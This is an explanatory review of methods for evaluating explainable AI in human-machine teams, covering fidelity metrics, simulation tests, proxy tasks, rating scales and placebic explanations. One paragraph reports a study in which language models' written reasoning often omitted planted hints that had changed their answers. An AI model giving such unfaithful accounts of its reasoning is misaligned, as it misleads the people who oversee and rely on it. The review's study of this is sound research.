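# How explainable AI is evaluated in human-machine teams, and where the evaluations fall short

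## What is explainable AI in a human-machine team, and what should an evaluation show?

Explainable AI (XAI) covers methods that give people information about how an AI system reaches its outputs. Most current AI systems learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. For example, a neural network that scores card payments for fraud combines a very large number of learned weights, and bank staff cannot tell from those weights why a payment received its score. An explanation method presents part of that computation in a form people can use, such as a list of the factors that raised the score.

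The term "explainable AI" is older, but it came into common use largely through a programme that DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, announced in 2016 and ran from 2017 to 2021. Gunning and Aha (2019), in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, give the agency's definition of an explainable system as one that can give a user its rationale, describe its strengths and weaknesses, and convey how it will behave in future. Eleven teams built such systems, and another worked on the psychology of explanation. Turek's DARPA slides, *Explainable AI (XAI)*, report that by 2021 the programme's user studies had enrolled 12,700 people, 10,800 of them working unsupervised. Participants preferred systems that explained their decisions, but explanations improved their performance only when the task was hard enough for the help to matter.

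### Advising and acting

A human-machine team is a person and an AI system working on a shared task. In *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way*, Berretta, Tausch and colleagues (2023) drew a stricter definition from the literature, which includes interdependent work, roles that adapt along the way, and shared situation awareness, meaning a common grasp of what is happening and what will happen next. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) object that such definitions are too abstract to distinguish a teammate from a tool. They sorted 54 experiments by how the members worked together.

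In the largest group, 18 experiments, an AI advises and a person decides. At a bank, for example, the system might flag a payment and a fraud analyst would choose whether to block it. In many of the other experiments, the AI and the person both act. Hughes and Habli describe a reconnaissance flight with an AI navigator, a human pilot and a human photographer, and a space combat game in which one person fights alongside five to seven AI players. At the bank, a software agent might freeze suspicious accounts by itself while the analyst phones customers. Hughes and Habli's count probably understates how common advice experiments are, because they kept only papers with "human-AI team" in the title or keywords, and many studies of AI advice never use the phrase.

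The two arrangements put different demands on an explanation. An analyst who makes the final decision can usually stop to read the explanation first, but a person working beside an acting system has their own task, and the system keeps acting whether or not they have finished reading. In one experiment from *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (2022), participants shared a task in the video game Minecraft with a robot teammate, which they could ignore or deliberately disturb to see how it reacted. The researchers admitted only people with at least 20 hours of Minecraft experience, so that participants would not have to learn the controls while also learning how the robot behaved.

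DARPA made a similar distinction between an analyst who receives recommendations and an operator who directs autonomous vehicles. But the operator's role was closer to supervising the vehicles than to working alongside them, because the operator read the explanations in a review after the mission and then decided which tasks to delegate next time.

### Kinds of explanation

Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, use fraud detection to show that a yes or no is not enough, because people also need to know which factors led to the flag and how certain the prediction is. Suppose a bank's system flags a €900 payment made at 3 a.m. from a phone the customer has never used. The table gives invented examples of what the bank's analyst might see.

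| Type of explanation | What the analyst sees |
|---|---|
| Feature importance | New phone +0.41, time of day +0.22, long-standing customer −0.10 |
| Examples | The three most similar past payments, two of them confirmed frauds |
| Counterfactual | "From the customer's usual phone, this payment would have passed" |
| Decision rule or tree | "If the phone is new and the amount is over €500, flag" |
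| Status message | "Account frozen; checking the recipient" |
| Free text | A short paragraph in ordinary language on why the payment looks unusual |

These types differ in how closely they match the underlying model. If the bank's system is a decision tree, showing the tree shows the whole computation. Feature importance scores for a neural network are often approximations, made by varying the inputs and observing how the output changes. Free text can be even less exact. Paterakis and colleagues propose using a language model to turn the output of other explanation methods into prose suited to each reader, and each translation is another chance to misstate what the fraud model computed.

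Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one output, while a global explanation covers the system's general behaviour. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) use the rejection of a particular loan application as an example of when a local explanation is needed, and the search for bias as an example for a global one. Most of the explanations in the table are local, but a full decision tree and feature importance scores averaged over all payments are global. The difference matters in a team because a person working beside an acting system constantly needs to predict what it will do, and a correct explanation of one flagged payment may be little help in predicting how the system will treat the next.

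### The chain from explanation to performance

Why should an explanation improve a team's work at all? Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, set out the reasoning that most evaluations assume. Good explanations help a user form a good mental model, that is, an internal picture of how the AI behaves. The mental model then leads to appropriate trust and to better performance. They put the words "by hypothesis" in front of this account, and the caution was justified. With a check on the explanation's accuracy added at the start, the chain has four links:

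1. **Fidelity.** The explanation matches what the AI system actually computes.
2. **Understanding.** The person can use the explanation to build a correct mental model. A common test is simulatability: how well the person predicts the AI's output.
3. **Appropriate reliance.** The person follows the AI when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong. Following it when it is wrong is over-reliance.
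4. **Team performance.** The person and the AI together get better results than they would without the explanation.

An explanation can be faithful to how a system works without giving users what they need to understand it. Expert systems, the rule-based programs that came before today's learned models, could print a trace of their own inference steps. Such a trace is about as faithful as an explanation can be, but Gunning and Aha note that it still didn't give users enough to understand the system. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) describes an experiment by Kulesza and colleagues with a music recommender, in which the completeness of the explanations affected users' understanding more than their soundness did. Rong, Leemann and colleagues later reviewed 97 papers with user studies in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022).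 They found that explanations tended to make people feel they understood more, but tests of their actual understanding gave mixed results.

Users can also understand a system without knowing when to rely on it. One DARPA team built a system that explained its readings of chest scans by showing similar scans from its training. Turek reports that radiologists who used it could predict the algorithm's answer better than they could predict whether the patient had a collapsed lung. By that measure they understood the algorithm, but a doctor who knows what it will answer still has to judge whether the answer is right for the patient.

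Whether reliance on the AI leads to better performance depends on what the team is compared with. *Measure Utility, Gain Trust* (Davis, Glenski and colleagues, 2020) recommends measuring the person alone, the AI alone, the person with the AI, and the person with the AI and its explanation. Imagine that the analyst alone judges 70 payments in 100 correctly, the AI alone 85, the two together 78, and the two together with explanations 82. The explanations help the team judge four more payments in 100 correctly, but the bank would still do better to let the AI decide alone. A team achieves complementary performance when it beats both the person alone and the AI alone, which is a much harder standard than doing better with explanations than without them.

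Teams can meet that standard. Davis and colleagues cite an experiment by Yang and colleagues in which people identified tree species from a picture of a single leaf, with help from an image classifier. People who saw only the classifier's answers scored about the same as the classifier alone, which suggests that they mostly copied it. People who also saw explanations scored higher than both. The researchers did not test people alone, because untrained participants had no reasonable chance at the task. DARPA later found that explanations help on hard tasks, which fits this result, so easy tasks may not show the same gain.

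Performance may have several parts, and one may improve while another gets worse. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) observes that a drone that stops to explain itself may be slower than one that does not, yet more likely to complete its mission. Whether the slower drone performs better overall depends on the mission.

### Three kinds of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim divided evaluations into three kinds according to who takes part and what they do, and researchers still use the division widely.

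In application-grounded evaluation, the intended users do the real task or part of it. For example, doctors diagnose patients, or students use a homework-hint system and then take a test. This gives direct evidence of team performance, and researchers can also record how users rely on the system. Doshi-Velez and Kim also want these experiments to include explanations written by people, as a benchmark for the machine's.

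In human-grounded evaluation, people who need not be experts do a simplified task. They might see an explanation and an input and predict the model's output (forward simulation), or work out what would have to change to get a different output (counterfactual simulation). Both tasks test understanding, and a simplified advice task can also test reliance. Doshi-Velez and Kim also list a task in which people choose the better of two explanations, but this records a preference and establishes none of the four links.

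Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people, and the term is used in two ways. Doshi-Velez and Kim used it for scoring a method on a formal proxy for interpretability, such as how few features a model uses, preferably after experiments with people had shown the proxy to be sound. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of explanation methods for language-processing models, uses it for checks on how well the explanation reflects the model. Only the survey's usage places it at the fidelity link, since a three-line summary of the fraud model would score well on brevity however much of the model it left out.

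Researchers tend towards the tests furthest from real work because they are cheaper. The same survey calls application-grounded evaluation rare in its field, and Rong and colleagues cite a figure that only about a fifth of XAI evaluations involve people. In research on human-machine teams, by contrast, performance was the aspect examined most often across the 104 experiments that Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) reviewed in *From testbeds to high-stakes work*. Doshi-Velez and Kim hoped to connect the cheap tests to the expensive ones with a large table of real tasks against explanation methods, where each cell would hold a method's measured success on that task. They conceded that the table would be expensive to fill, since every cell needs an experiment in a real application.

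### Comparing conditions

An evaluation with people needs something to compare the explanation with. DARPA's plan had four conditions: the system with explanations, the same system without them, the system with partial explanations, and a state-of-the-art system that could not produce explanations. The fourth was included because developers may give up some accuracy to make a system explainable, and comparing versions of that one system would not show the loss.

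Researchers can assign people to conditions in three ways. In a within-subjects design, each participant experiences every condition, so the same analyst works both with and without explanations. In a between-subjects design, each participant experiences only one, and the researchers compare groups. Davis and colleagues call the randomised version the "gold standard". A mixed design combines the two, for example by giving every analyst both easy and hard payments but only one type of explanation.

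A raw difference in scores is hard to compare across studies that used different tasks and scales. An effect size solves this by expressing the difference in standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely scores spread around their average. If analysts average 75 correct decisions with explanations and 70 without, and the standard deviation is 10, the effect size is (75 − 70) / 10 = 0.5. Hedges' g lowers this figure slightly because it tends to be too large in small samples. By convention, 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

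A large effect size can rest on little evidence. When Hoffman and colleagues tested their questionnaire on satisfaction with explanations, deliberately good explanations averaged 42.75 points and deliberately bad ones 30.00. They reported an effect size of 1.5 (Cohen's d, which is Hedges' g without the small-sample correction), nearly twice the conventional mark for a large effect. But only eight people gave ratings, and the difference fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

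## If an explanation is accurate about the model, do people understand the model?

Fidelity and understanding, the first two links in the chain, need different tests. Researchers can measure fidelity on a computer, but they need participants to measure understanding.

### Testing fidelity without people

One way to explain a complicated model is to train a simple one to imitate it. At the bank, a short decision tree might reproduce most of the neural network's decisions, and the tree would then be a surrogate for the network. If f(x) is the network's output for payment x and g(x) is the tree's, the tree's fidelity over n test payments is the share on which the two agree:

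fidelity = (1/n) × Σ 1[g(xᵢ) = f(xᵢ)]

The term inside the sum is 1 when the two outputs match and 0 when they differ. The formula does not include whether the payment was really fraudulent, so a faithful surrogate has to copy the network's mistakes too.

Suppose the network is right on 900 of 1,000 payments. The tree gives the same answer as the network on 880 of those 900, and on 40 of the 100 that the network gets wrong.

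| | Payments | Tree agrees with network | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network right | 900 | 880 | 97.8% |
| Network wrong | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| All payments | 1,000 | 920 | 92% |

Despite the tree's 92% fidelity, an analyst who had memorized it would predict only 40 of the network's 100 errors, which are the cases a teammate most needs to foresee. On the other 60, the tree disagrees with the network and, since a payment can only be flagged or let through, gives the correct answer. The analyst would wrongly expect the network to do the same. Even a perfect fraud detector built without reference to the network would agree with it on 900 payments and score 90%. When a model is usually right, then, high overall fidelity is weak evidence that a surrogate captures its errors. Researchers can address this by reporting fidelity on the errors separately.

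Feature importance scores need another kind of test because they make no predictions to compare with the model's. *RISE* (2018), which introduced a method for explaining image classifiers, uses a deletion test. The tester blacks out an image's pixels a few at a time, starting with those the explanation ranks highest, and after each step records the probability the model gives to its original answer. The score is the area under the curve of those probabilities. If the model relied on the top-ranked pixels, the probability falls quickly and the area is small, so a lower score is better. The insertion test adds pixels to an empty image, starting with the top-ranked ones, and there a higher score is better.

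Suppose a tester removes a quarter of the pixels at a time. With one explanation, the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.30, 0.10, 0.05 and 0, giving an area of about 0.23. With another, it falls from 0.90 to 0.85, 0.70, 0.40 and 0, giving an area of 0.60. The smaller area means the first explanation was better at finding the pixels the model depends on. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) adapts the same tests to models that locate objects in a picture. One weakness of these tests is that a photograph full of black patches looks unlike anything in the model's training data, so the patches themselves may cause part of the fall.

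A saliency map is a heat map over an image that marks the pixels that mattered most to a model's output. These maps are easy to believe because they often highlight the object the model has named. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two checks of whether a map depends on the model at all. In the first, they replaced an image classifier's learned weights with random numbers, working down from the output layer, and redrew the map. This erased everything the network had learned, so a map that described that learning should have changed. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network on the shuffled data. The network memorised more than 95% of the false labels but did no better than chance on new images. The researchers compare this to assigning diagnoses to CT scans at random, where a map that looks the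 same afterwards cannot have explained how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

The methods Gradients and GradCAM passed. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed, and in the first check their maps hardly changed however many weights the researchers scrambled. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, an image filter that involves no trained model. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird stayed visible after the researchers scrambled several layers, but the positive and negative scores that made up the picture no longer matched the originals. A person checking the map by eye could easily have accepted it.

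The verdict on particular methods has held up less well. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the outcome of the checks depends on the images and the task. Its experiments used pictures containing two objects, such as a digit and a shape, with separate networks trained to classify one or the other, so the researchers knew which object a good map should highlight. Guided Backpropagation passed these modified checks. The broader worry has lasted longer, and *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) still lists resemblance to edge detection as a frequent finding. It adds that different fidelity metrics can rank the same methods differently, which lets a developer choose the metric that favors their own method.

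### Testing understanding by prediction

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, used both of Doshi-Velez and Kim's simulation tasks but changed the counterfactual one. Participants saw an input, the model's output and an explanation, and then predicted the output for an edited input, rather than having to find an edit that would change the output. For example, the bank's analyst might see why the network flagged the €900 payment at 3 a.m. and be asked whether it would also flag the payment at 3 p.m. This version is easier to run on a large scale, and *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) still defines counterfactual simulation this way.

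Hase and Bansal also noticed that the forward test, predicting the model's output, can be trivially easy. LIME, a widely used method, explains an output by fitting a simple linear model to the AI's behaviour around one input. Its display includes the predicted probability, so anyone who reads it already knows the output. Hase and Bansal therefore explained one set of cases and tested people on another. Participants first studied 16 cases with the model's outputs but no explanations, and predicted its outputs for new cases. They then studied the same 16 cases with explanations and predicted the new cases again. In the counterfactual test, participants predicted outputs for edited inputs, first without explanations of the originals and then with them.

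The models were two neural networks, one that judged film reviews positive or negative and one that predicted from personal records whether someone earned over $50,000. Hase and Bansal chose the forward test's cases so that each network was wrong on half of them, which meant that a participant who ignored the network and gave the correct label every time would have scored 50%. The participants were 32 students who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Some took a second test with different data and a different method, for a total of 39 tests and 2,166 responses.

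Before seeing explanations, participants predicted about 63% of outputs correctly for the reviews and 71% for the income records. The table shows how much their accuracy changed afterwards, in percentage points. The two middle columns combine both kinds of test, and the last two combine both kinds of data. Bold marks the statistically significant results.

| Method | What participants saw | Reviews | Income records | Forward | Counterfactual |
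|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Weights for the main features | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | A rule that nearly fixes the output | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | The most similar known case | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| Decision boundary | Edits that flip the output | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | All four together | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Two of the twenty results are significant, but at the usual 5% threshold about one would be significant by chance. Participants also predicted the same cases twice, so practice alone might have raised their scores. But most margins of error were around 8 to 13 points either way, wide enough to hide a useful gain. The experiment therefore found little evidence that these explanations help people predict a model, but it is far from showing that they don't help. Participants' own ratings did not reliably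 indicate which explanations had helped.

In one of the failures, an explanation was accurate but didn't reliably help people predict the model's verdict. The Anchor explanation for a positive review was a single word, "bittersweet", meaning that a review containing it would very probably get the same verdict. The edited review replaced that word with "teary", so the rule no longer applied, and the network's verdict switched to negative. Only 7 of 13 predictions on this item were correct across all methods. Hase and Bansal concede that their edited reviews often don't read like real ones, which may have made the verdicts unusually hard to predict.

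Later researchers have applied the simulation test to language models. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* cites work by Limpijankit and colleagues (2025) on text-generation tasks. In that work, explanations improved people's or simulators' predictions of the model more on tasks that required skill than on tasks that required knowledge. How much an explanation helps seems to depend heavily on the task, as it did in 2020. These results don't establish whether a good score on a simulation test carries over to real work.

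### A complete explanation that people used badly

When someone fails a simulation test on a neural network, the result doesn't show whether the explanation was inaccurate or the person could not use it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, avoided this problem by using a model simple enough to show in full, a linear regression that estimated apartment prices in New York, adding $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. In four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online, the researchers varied how they presented the model but kept its predictions the same.

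The first experiment had 1,250 participants in five groups. Four groups had a model that estimated apartment prices from either two or eight features, and they saw either its formula or only its estimates. The fifth group had no model. For each apartment, participants with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. The gap between their guess and the model's prediction measured how well they could simulate the model.

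People who saw the two-feature formula simulated the model best, as the researchers had expected. Those who saw the eight-feature formula did worse than people who saw no formula. The researchers had not planned this comparison, but the same pattern appeared in their second experiment. Both formulas were the model itself, so their fidelity was perfect, as it was by construction in the Minecraft experiment. But predicting a price from eight features requires working out the sum, and few people can do that in their heads for apartment after apartment.

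Even the people who understood the model best did not make better use of it. On ordinary apartments, people who saw the two-feature model's formula followed its estimates no more closely than people who saw only the eight-feature model's estimates followed those. Following the model more closely would have helped, because its estimates were better than their own.

The last test apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model's estimate was far too high because the model does not adjust for how many bathrooms a one-bedroom apartment can sensibly have. Surprisingly, people who could see the formula stayed closer to this bad estimate than people who could not, although the formula contained everything they needed to spot the problem. The second experiment, with 750 people and apartment prices cut to a tenth, gave the same result.

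In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and the formula did not make them worse at correcting it. The researchers suspected that the formula had drawn people's attention away from the apartment, so they ran a fourth experiment with another 800 people. Half of them saw a message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The formula again made people worse at correcting the model if they didn't see the message, but made no significant difference if they did.

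The researchers also suggested that the guessing step caused some of the harm. People without the formula seem to have assumed, wrongly, that the model would allow for the odd layout. Their guesses at its prediction were therefore too low, and a low guess may have pulled their own estimate down towards a sensible price. If so, a worse mental model led to a better decision. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the effect remained in the fourth experiment, which left out the guessing step.

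These results come from members of the public using one very simple model, and the clearest ones concern apartments the researchers invented. Doctors or fraud analysts might not miss mistakes in the same way. But Haufe and colleagues point to a growing number of later studies in which people's predictions of an AI's performance, based on its explanations, were unrelated to its actual performance.

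### Misread explanations and convincing ones

Readers can also draw a false conclusion from an accurate explanation. Haufe and colleagues describe a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a model has to adjust for age to predict the disease well. Suppose 120 is normal at age 40 and 140 is normal at age 70. A reading of 145 is then 25 above normal for a 40-year-old but only 5 above normal for a 70-year-old. A linear model accounts for this by giving age a negative weight. An explanation that reports this weight describes the model exactly, but a doctor might take it to mean that growing older protects against the disease.

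Age in this example is a suppressor variable, which means it has no relation to the outcome itself but improves the prediction by removing irrelevant variation from another feature. Fidelity tests do not catch the misreading, because deleting age makes the model worse, which appears to confirm that age is important. Haufe and colleagues report that many popular methods give importance to suppressors, including LIME, integrated gradients, counterfactual explanations and SHAP, which divides a prediction among the features that contributed to it. The same ambiguity arises when a hiring model puts weight on an applicant's sex. The model might be favouring one sex, or it might be using sex to remove a difference between the sexes from another score.

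How much this matters depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone who only needs to predict the model's output needs to know about the weight on age, because changing the age changes the output. Someone who wants to know what causes the disease, or whether the model treats people fairly, needs information about the data, which feature importance scores don't contain.

The opposite failure is an explanation that convinces people without being faithful to the model. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) calls convincingness "plausibility" and faithfulness "correctness", and warns against using one to test the other. If a saliency map highlights the sky in a photograph of a bird, the classifier may be relying on the sky, or the map may be wrong. A person cannot tell which by looking at the map. A map that highlights the bird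 could also be wrong, but people are much less likely to question it.

Language models can produce fluent reasoning before they answer. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) planted hints in 498 multiple-choice questions and tested whether the reasoning of 12 openly available models mentioned the hint when it had changed the answer. Depending on the model, the reasoning mentioned the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of those cases, so a reader could easily miss what had decided the answer.

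### How often researchers check

A claim that a method makes AI understandable needs to be tested with people. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) tried to count how often researchers do this. With a professional librarian, they searched Scopus, a large database of academic papers, and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Of these, 253 contained terms that suggested an evaluation with people. They read those 253 and found that 128, or 0.7% of all the papers found, reported a human study of some kind.

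That figure is almost certainly too low. The search covered only titles and abstracts, so it missed any paper that mentions its human study only in the body. The search terms paired "human" or "user" with words such as "experiment", "test", "evaluation", "feedback" and "interview", but not with "study". An abstract with the phrase "a user study with 200 participants" would not have counted unless it also used one of the listed phrases. For example, the abstract of the apartment experiments reports 3,800 participants but contains none of the listed phrases.

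Suh and colleagues anticipated part of this objection and replied that even if their search were wrong by a factor of ten, the share of papers with human studies would be only 7%. Nauta and colleagues found a much higher share. They examined 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at twelve major computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020, and 1 in 5 included an evaluation with users. A third relied entirely on examples that looked convincing. Suh's collection would need about 28 times as many human studies as the search found to reach 1 in 5.

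A narrow search alone may not explain such a large gap, but the two counts also cover different papers. Nauta and colleagues looked at new methods in leading venues, where the case for testing with users is strongest. Suh and colleagues included any paper with the right keywords, and they acknowledge that some of these use explanations for scientific discovery, where a user study may be unnecessary. By either count, most papers do not test their explanations with users, but 0.7% is best treated as a lower bound, and 1 in 5 as an estimate for new methods at major conferences up to 2020.

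A human study also doesn't necessarily test understanding. Of the 128 human studies that Suh and colleagues confirmed, 13 did not report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Many only asked participants whether they found the method explainable, or had them choose between the new explanation and an obviously bad one.

### The case for formal criteria

Suh and colleagues call testing with people the gold standard for claims of explainability. Haufe and colleagues think the field first needs to define what a correct explanation is, which they say the inventors of most explanation methods never do. LIME's inventors, for instance, did not define which features it should highlight, so whatever it highlights counts as important. Without such a definition, nobody can show that a method has failed.

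Some researchers propose starting with what a particular group of users needs to know, turning that into a formal requirement, and only then designing a method to meet it. One such requirement is that a feature should receive importance only if it has a statistical association with the outcome. Methods fail this requirement if they give importance to suppressors, which are features that improve a model's predictions but have no statistical association with the outcome themselves. Researchers can also build test data for which they know the right answer. For example, they can add artificial lesions to brain scans, train a model to classify the scans, and check whether an explanation highlights the lesions.

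Haufe and colleagues are also right that people are poor judges of whether an explanation is correct. An expert may reject an accurate explanation because the model has found a pattern that doctors don't yet know about, or accept a false one because it fits what they already believe. Some researchers cited by Nauta and colleagues argue that user studies favor simple explanations that match people's expectations over those closer to what the network does.

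These objections apply mainly to studies in which people judge the explanation. They apply less to simulation tests, which compare a person's prediction with what the model did, whether or not the person liked the explanation. When people fail to predict the model, a simulation test alone doesn't show why. A formal check of the explanation's accuracy can help show whether the problem lies in the explanation or in how it was presented.

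Formal criteria cannot replace testing with people, though. The eight-feature apartment formula described its model perfectly, but people who read it predicted the model's outputs less accurately than people who had read nothing. Haufe and colleagues also call for explanations that suit human cognition, but they place this in the last of six steps, after the work on correctness. They accept that no proof can establish whether a formal requirement captures what users meant when they asked for an explanation. They recommend that people from several disciplines agree on this while users are still being asked what they need.

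## Can ratings, practice tasks or simulated users stand in for real use?

To find out whether an explanation helps its fraud analysts, a bank would ideally have them work through real payments with and without it. That would take skilled staff away from their jobs, and the bank might wait weeks to learn which payments were fraudulent. Researchers therefore often recruit members of the public instead of experts, simulate the AI, set a simpler proxy task, or ask people to rate the explanation. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how people rely on AI advice. Twenty used novices, and seven simulated the AI.

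A substitute can give the wrong scores and still be useful. A developer choosing between two explanations needs to know which works better, so the substitute has to rank them in the same order as real use would. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, compare this to two badly calibrated thermometers, which can still put temperatures in the right order. They wrote their condition for language models that stand in for people, but it applies to any substitute scored on the same scale as the real task. If μ(A) and μ(B) are the average scores in real use with explanations A and B, and ε(A) and ε(B) are the substitute's errors, the order is sure to survive when

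|ε(A) − ε(B)| < |μ(A) − μ(B)|

Suppose analysts judge 82 of 100 payments correctly with explanation A and 78 with explanation B. A substitute for real use that gives scores of 92 and 90 is off by 10 and 12, but it still ranks A first because those errors differ by only 2, less than the true gap of 4. If it gave 92 and 93, the errors would differ by 5 and B would wrongly rank first. Substitutes are therefore safest for comparing explanations whose scores in real use differ a lot.

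### The same explanations in two tasks

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested the same kinds of explanation in a proxy task and in a real decision. Both tasks used 24 photographs of plates of food and a simulated AI that decided whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients on each plate. The AI was right 75% of the time. It explained its decisions with either four photographs of plates it treated as similar or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised.

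In the proxy task, a kind of simulation test, participants saw the plate's true fat content and an explanation, and predicted what the AI would decide. In the real task, participants decided for themselves whether the plate was over the limit. The researchers recruited everyone online and analysed data from 183 people in the proxy task and 102 in the real one. In the real task, 18 people had no AI, 19 saw its recommendations without explanations, and 65 saw recommendations with explanations. Everyone who saw explanations had examples in one half of the session and ingredient lists in the other.

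| | Proxy task: examples | Proxy task: ingredients | Real task: examples | Real task: ingredients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Share who preferred it | 62% | 38% | 37% | 63% |
| Correct answers when the AI erred | 40% | 41% | 63% | 48% |

People trusted and preferred the examples in the proxy task. In the real task they trusted and preferred the ingredient lists, but they overruled the AI's mistakes more often when they saw the examples. A developer who went by the real task's ratings would have picked the explanation that led people to accept more of the AI's mistakes. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results.

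The case against the proxy task is weaker than the case against the ratings. Participants' prediction scores were 64% with either explanation, and overall accuracy in the real task did not differ significantly either. The only difference the prediction scores did not reflect was the 15-point gap in accuracy when the AI was wrong. Participants in the proxy task also happened to rate the examples higher, so a developer who followed their ratings would have chosen the explanation that was better for catching errors.

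Explanations of either kind also seemed to help. Without the AI, participants were right 46% of the time, which is no better than guessing. They were right 68% of the time with recommendations alone and 74% with explanations. But the statistical test of that six-point gain treated 2,016 answers from 84 people as independent, which makes the gain look more certain than it is. Even with explanations, participants did no better than the AI alone, which was right 75% of the time.

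Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the ratings reversed because the two tasks required different amounts of effort. Nobody could do the proxy task without studying the explanations, and 61% of participants said the ingredient lists took more thought, so they preferred the easier examples. In the real task, people could accept a recommendation without working through the reasons for it. Some may have skipped the demanding lists and trusted the AI anyway, or taken a harder explanation as a sign of a more competent system. The researchers did not measure how closely anyone read the explanations, so this is still a guess.

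A small follow-up study is consistent with this. Eleven people, mostly graduate students, did the real task in person while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the examples, as people had in the proxy task. Talking through each decision may have made them study the explanations. If so, a standard method for observing users changed their behavior. But the participants may also have had different preferences from people recruited online.

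### What rating scales ask

Most scales present a statement and ask how much the participant agrees, usually on five or seven points. Buçinca and colleagues measured trust with "I trust this AI to assess the fat content of food" and perceived understanding with "I understand how the AI made this recommendation." Other researchers average several statements. Hoffman and colleagues, for example, checked nine questions about satisfaction for content validity, meaning whether each one belongs in a measure of satisfaction. Five of the 22 experiments in the reliance review used an established questionnaire on trust in automation, and eight asked people how confident they were in their decisions.

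Researchers can check whether people's answers are consistent if they use several statements instead of a single question. But Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) point out in *Perceived System Predictability* that questions about explanations are usually written for one experiment and never validated. Even a well-designed question about understanding measures only how well people think they understand.

People often overestimate how well they understand an AI system. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) describes an experiment by Chromik and colleagues (2021) in which people read explanations of single outputs and felt they understood the system. Their ratings of their own understanding fell after they took a test of their mental model. People think they know how something works until they have to use the knowledge, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. A questionnaire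 given before any test will therefore measure people's confidence when it is highest.

An explanation can also get better ratings because it hides a problem. Buçinca and colleagues cite work by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times more when they saw misleading explanations than when they saw truthful ones that revealed the bias.

### Explanations with nothing in them

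A placebic explanation looks like an explanation but adds no information. The idea comes from a 1978 study by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, who found that people would accept an uninformative excuse if the inconvenience was small. In 2019, Eiband and colleagues reported a similar effect with a system that recommended food, where placebic explanations raised trust as much as real ones.

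Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, tested whether ratings could tell the two apart. Participants recruited online practised chess puzzles with an AI assistant that recommended moves. One group got no explanations, another got empty ones such as "This move is the most advantageous", and the last got useful ones such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". The researchers wrote all the explanations themselves. Everyone then solved up to five puzzles without help, and each attempt earned the score

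score = 1 / √(moves × seconds)

The group with useful explanations scored 0.129 on average, significantly higher than the 0.102 of the group with empty explanations. A puzzle solved in the minimum two moves gets those scores if it takes 30 and 48 seconds, respectively. The group without explanations averaged 0.110, which was not significantly different from either. No two groups differed significantly in satisfaction with the practice, satisfaction with the assistant or the perceived power of the explanations.

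This evidence is weaker than it looks. The researchers discarded attempts that were unfinished, very slow or full of mistakes, which cut the test data from 371 attempts to 208 and left 70 people, with only 20 to 25 in each group. Discarding such attempts after assigning people to groups can distort the comparison between the groups. Only 96 people answered the questionnaire, so a modest difference in satisfaction could easily have gone undetected.

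The experiment in *Beyond Satisfaction* was larger, with 189 people in three equal groups. Each chose the age at which an imaginary American should start drawing Social Security, the US state pension, to receive the most money over a lifetime. An online calculator supplied the right answers, and the researchers again wrote the explanations. An empty explanation might be that filing at 70 would pay the most in the long run, which participants already knew from the answer. A useful one added that someone with a long lifespan should file later to get larger monthly payments. After ten practice cases, participants did ten more without help.

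In the test, people who had seen useful explanations were wrong by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 for those who had seen empty ones and 2.87 for those who had seen none. Only the difference between useful and empty explanations was statistically significant, but the group with useful explanations also earned higher accuracy bonuses than both other groups. This time the researchers tested directly whether the two groups given explanations were equally satisfied with the assistant, counting average ratings within half a point of each other on a seven-point scale as equivalent. The results narrowly supported equivalence.

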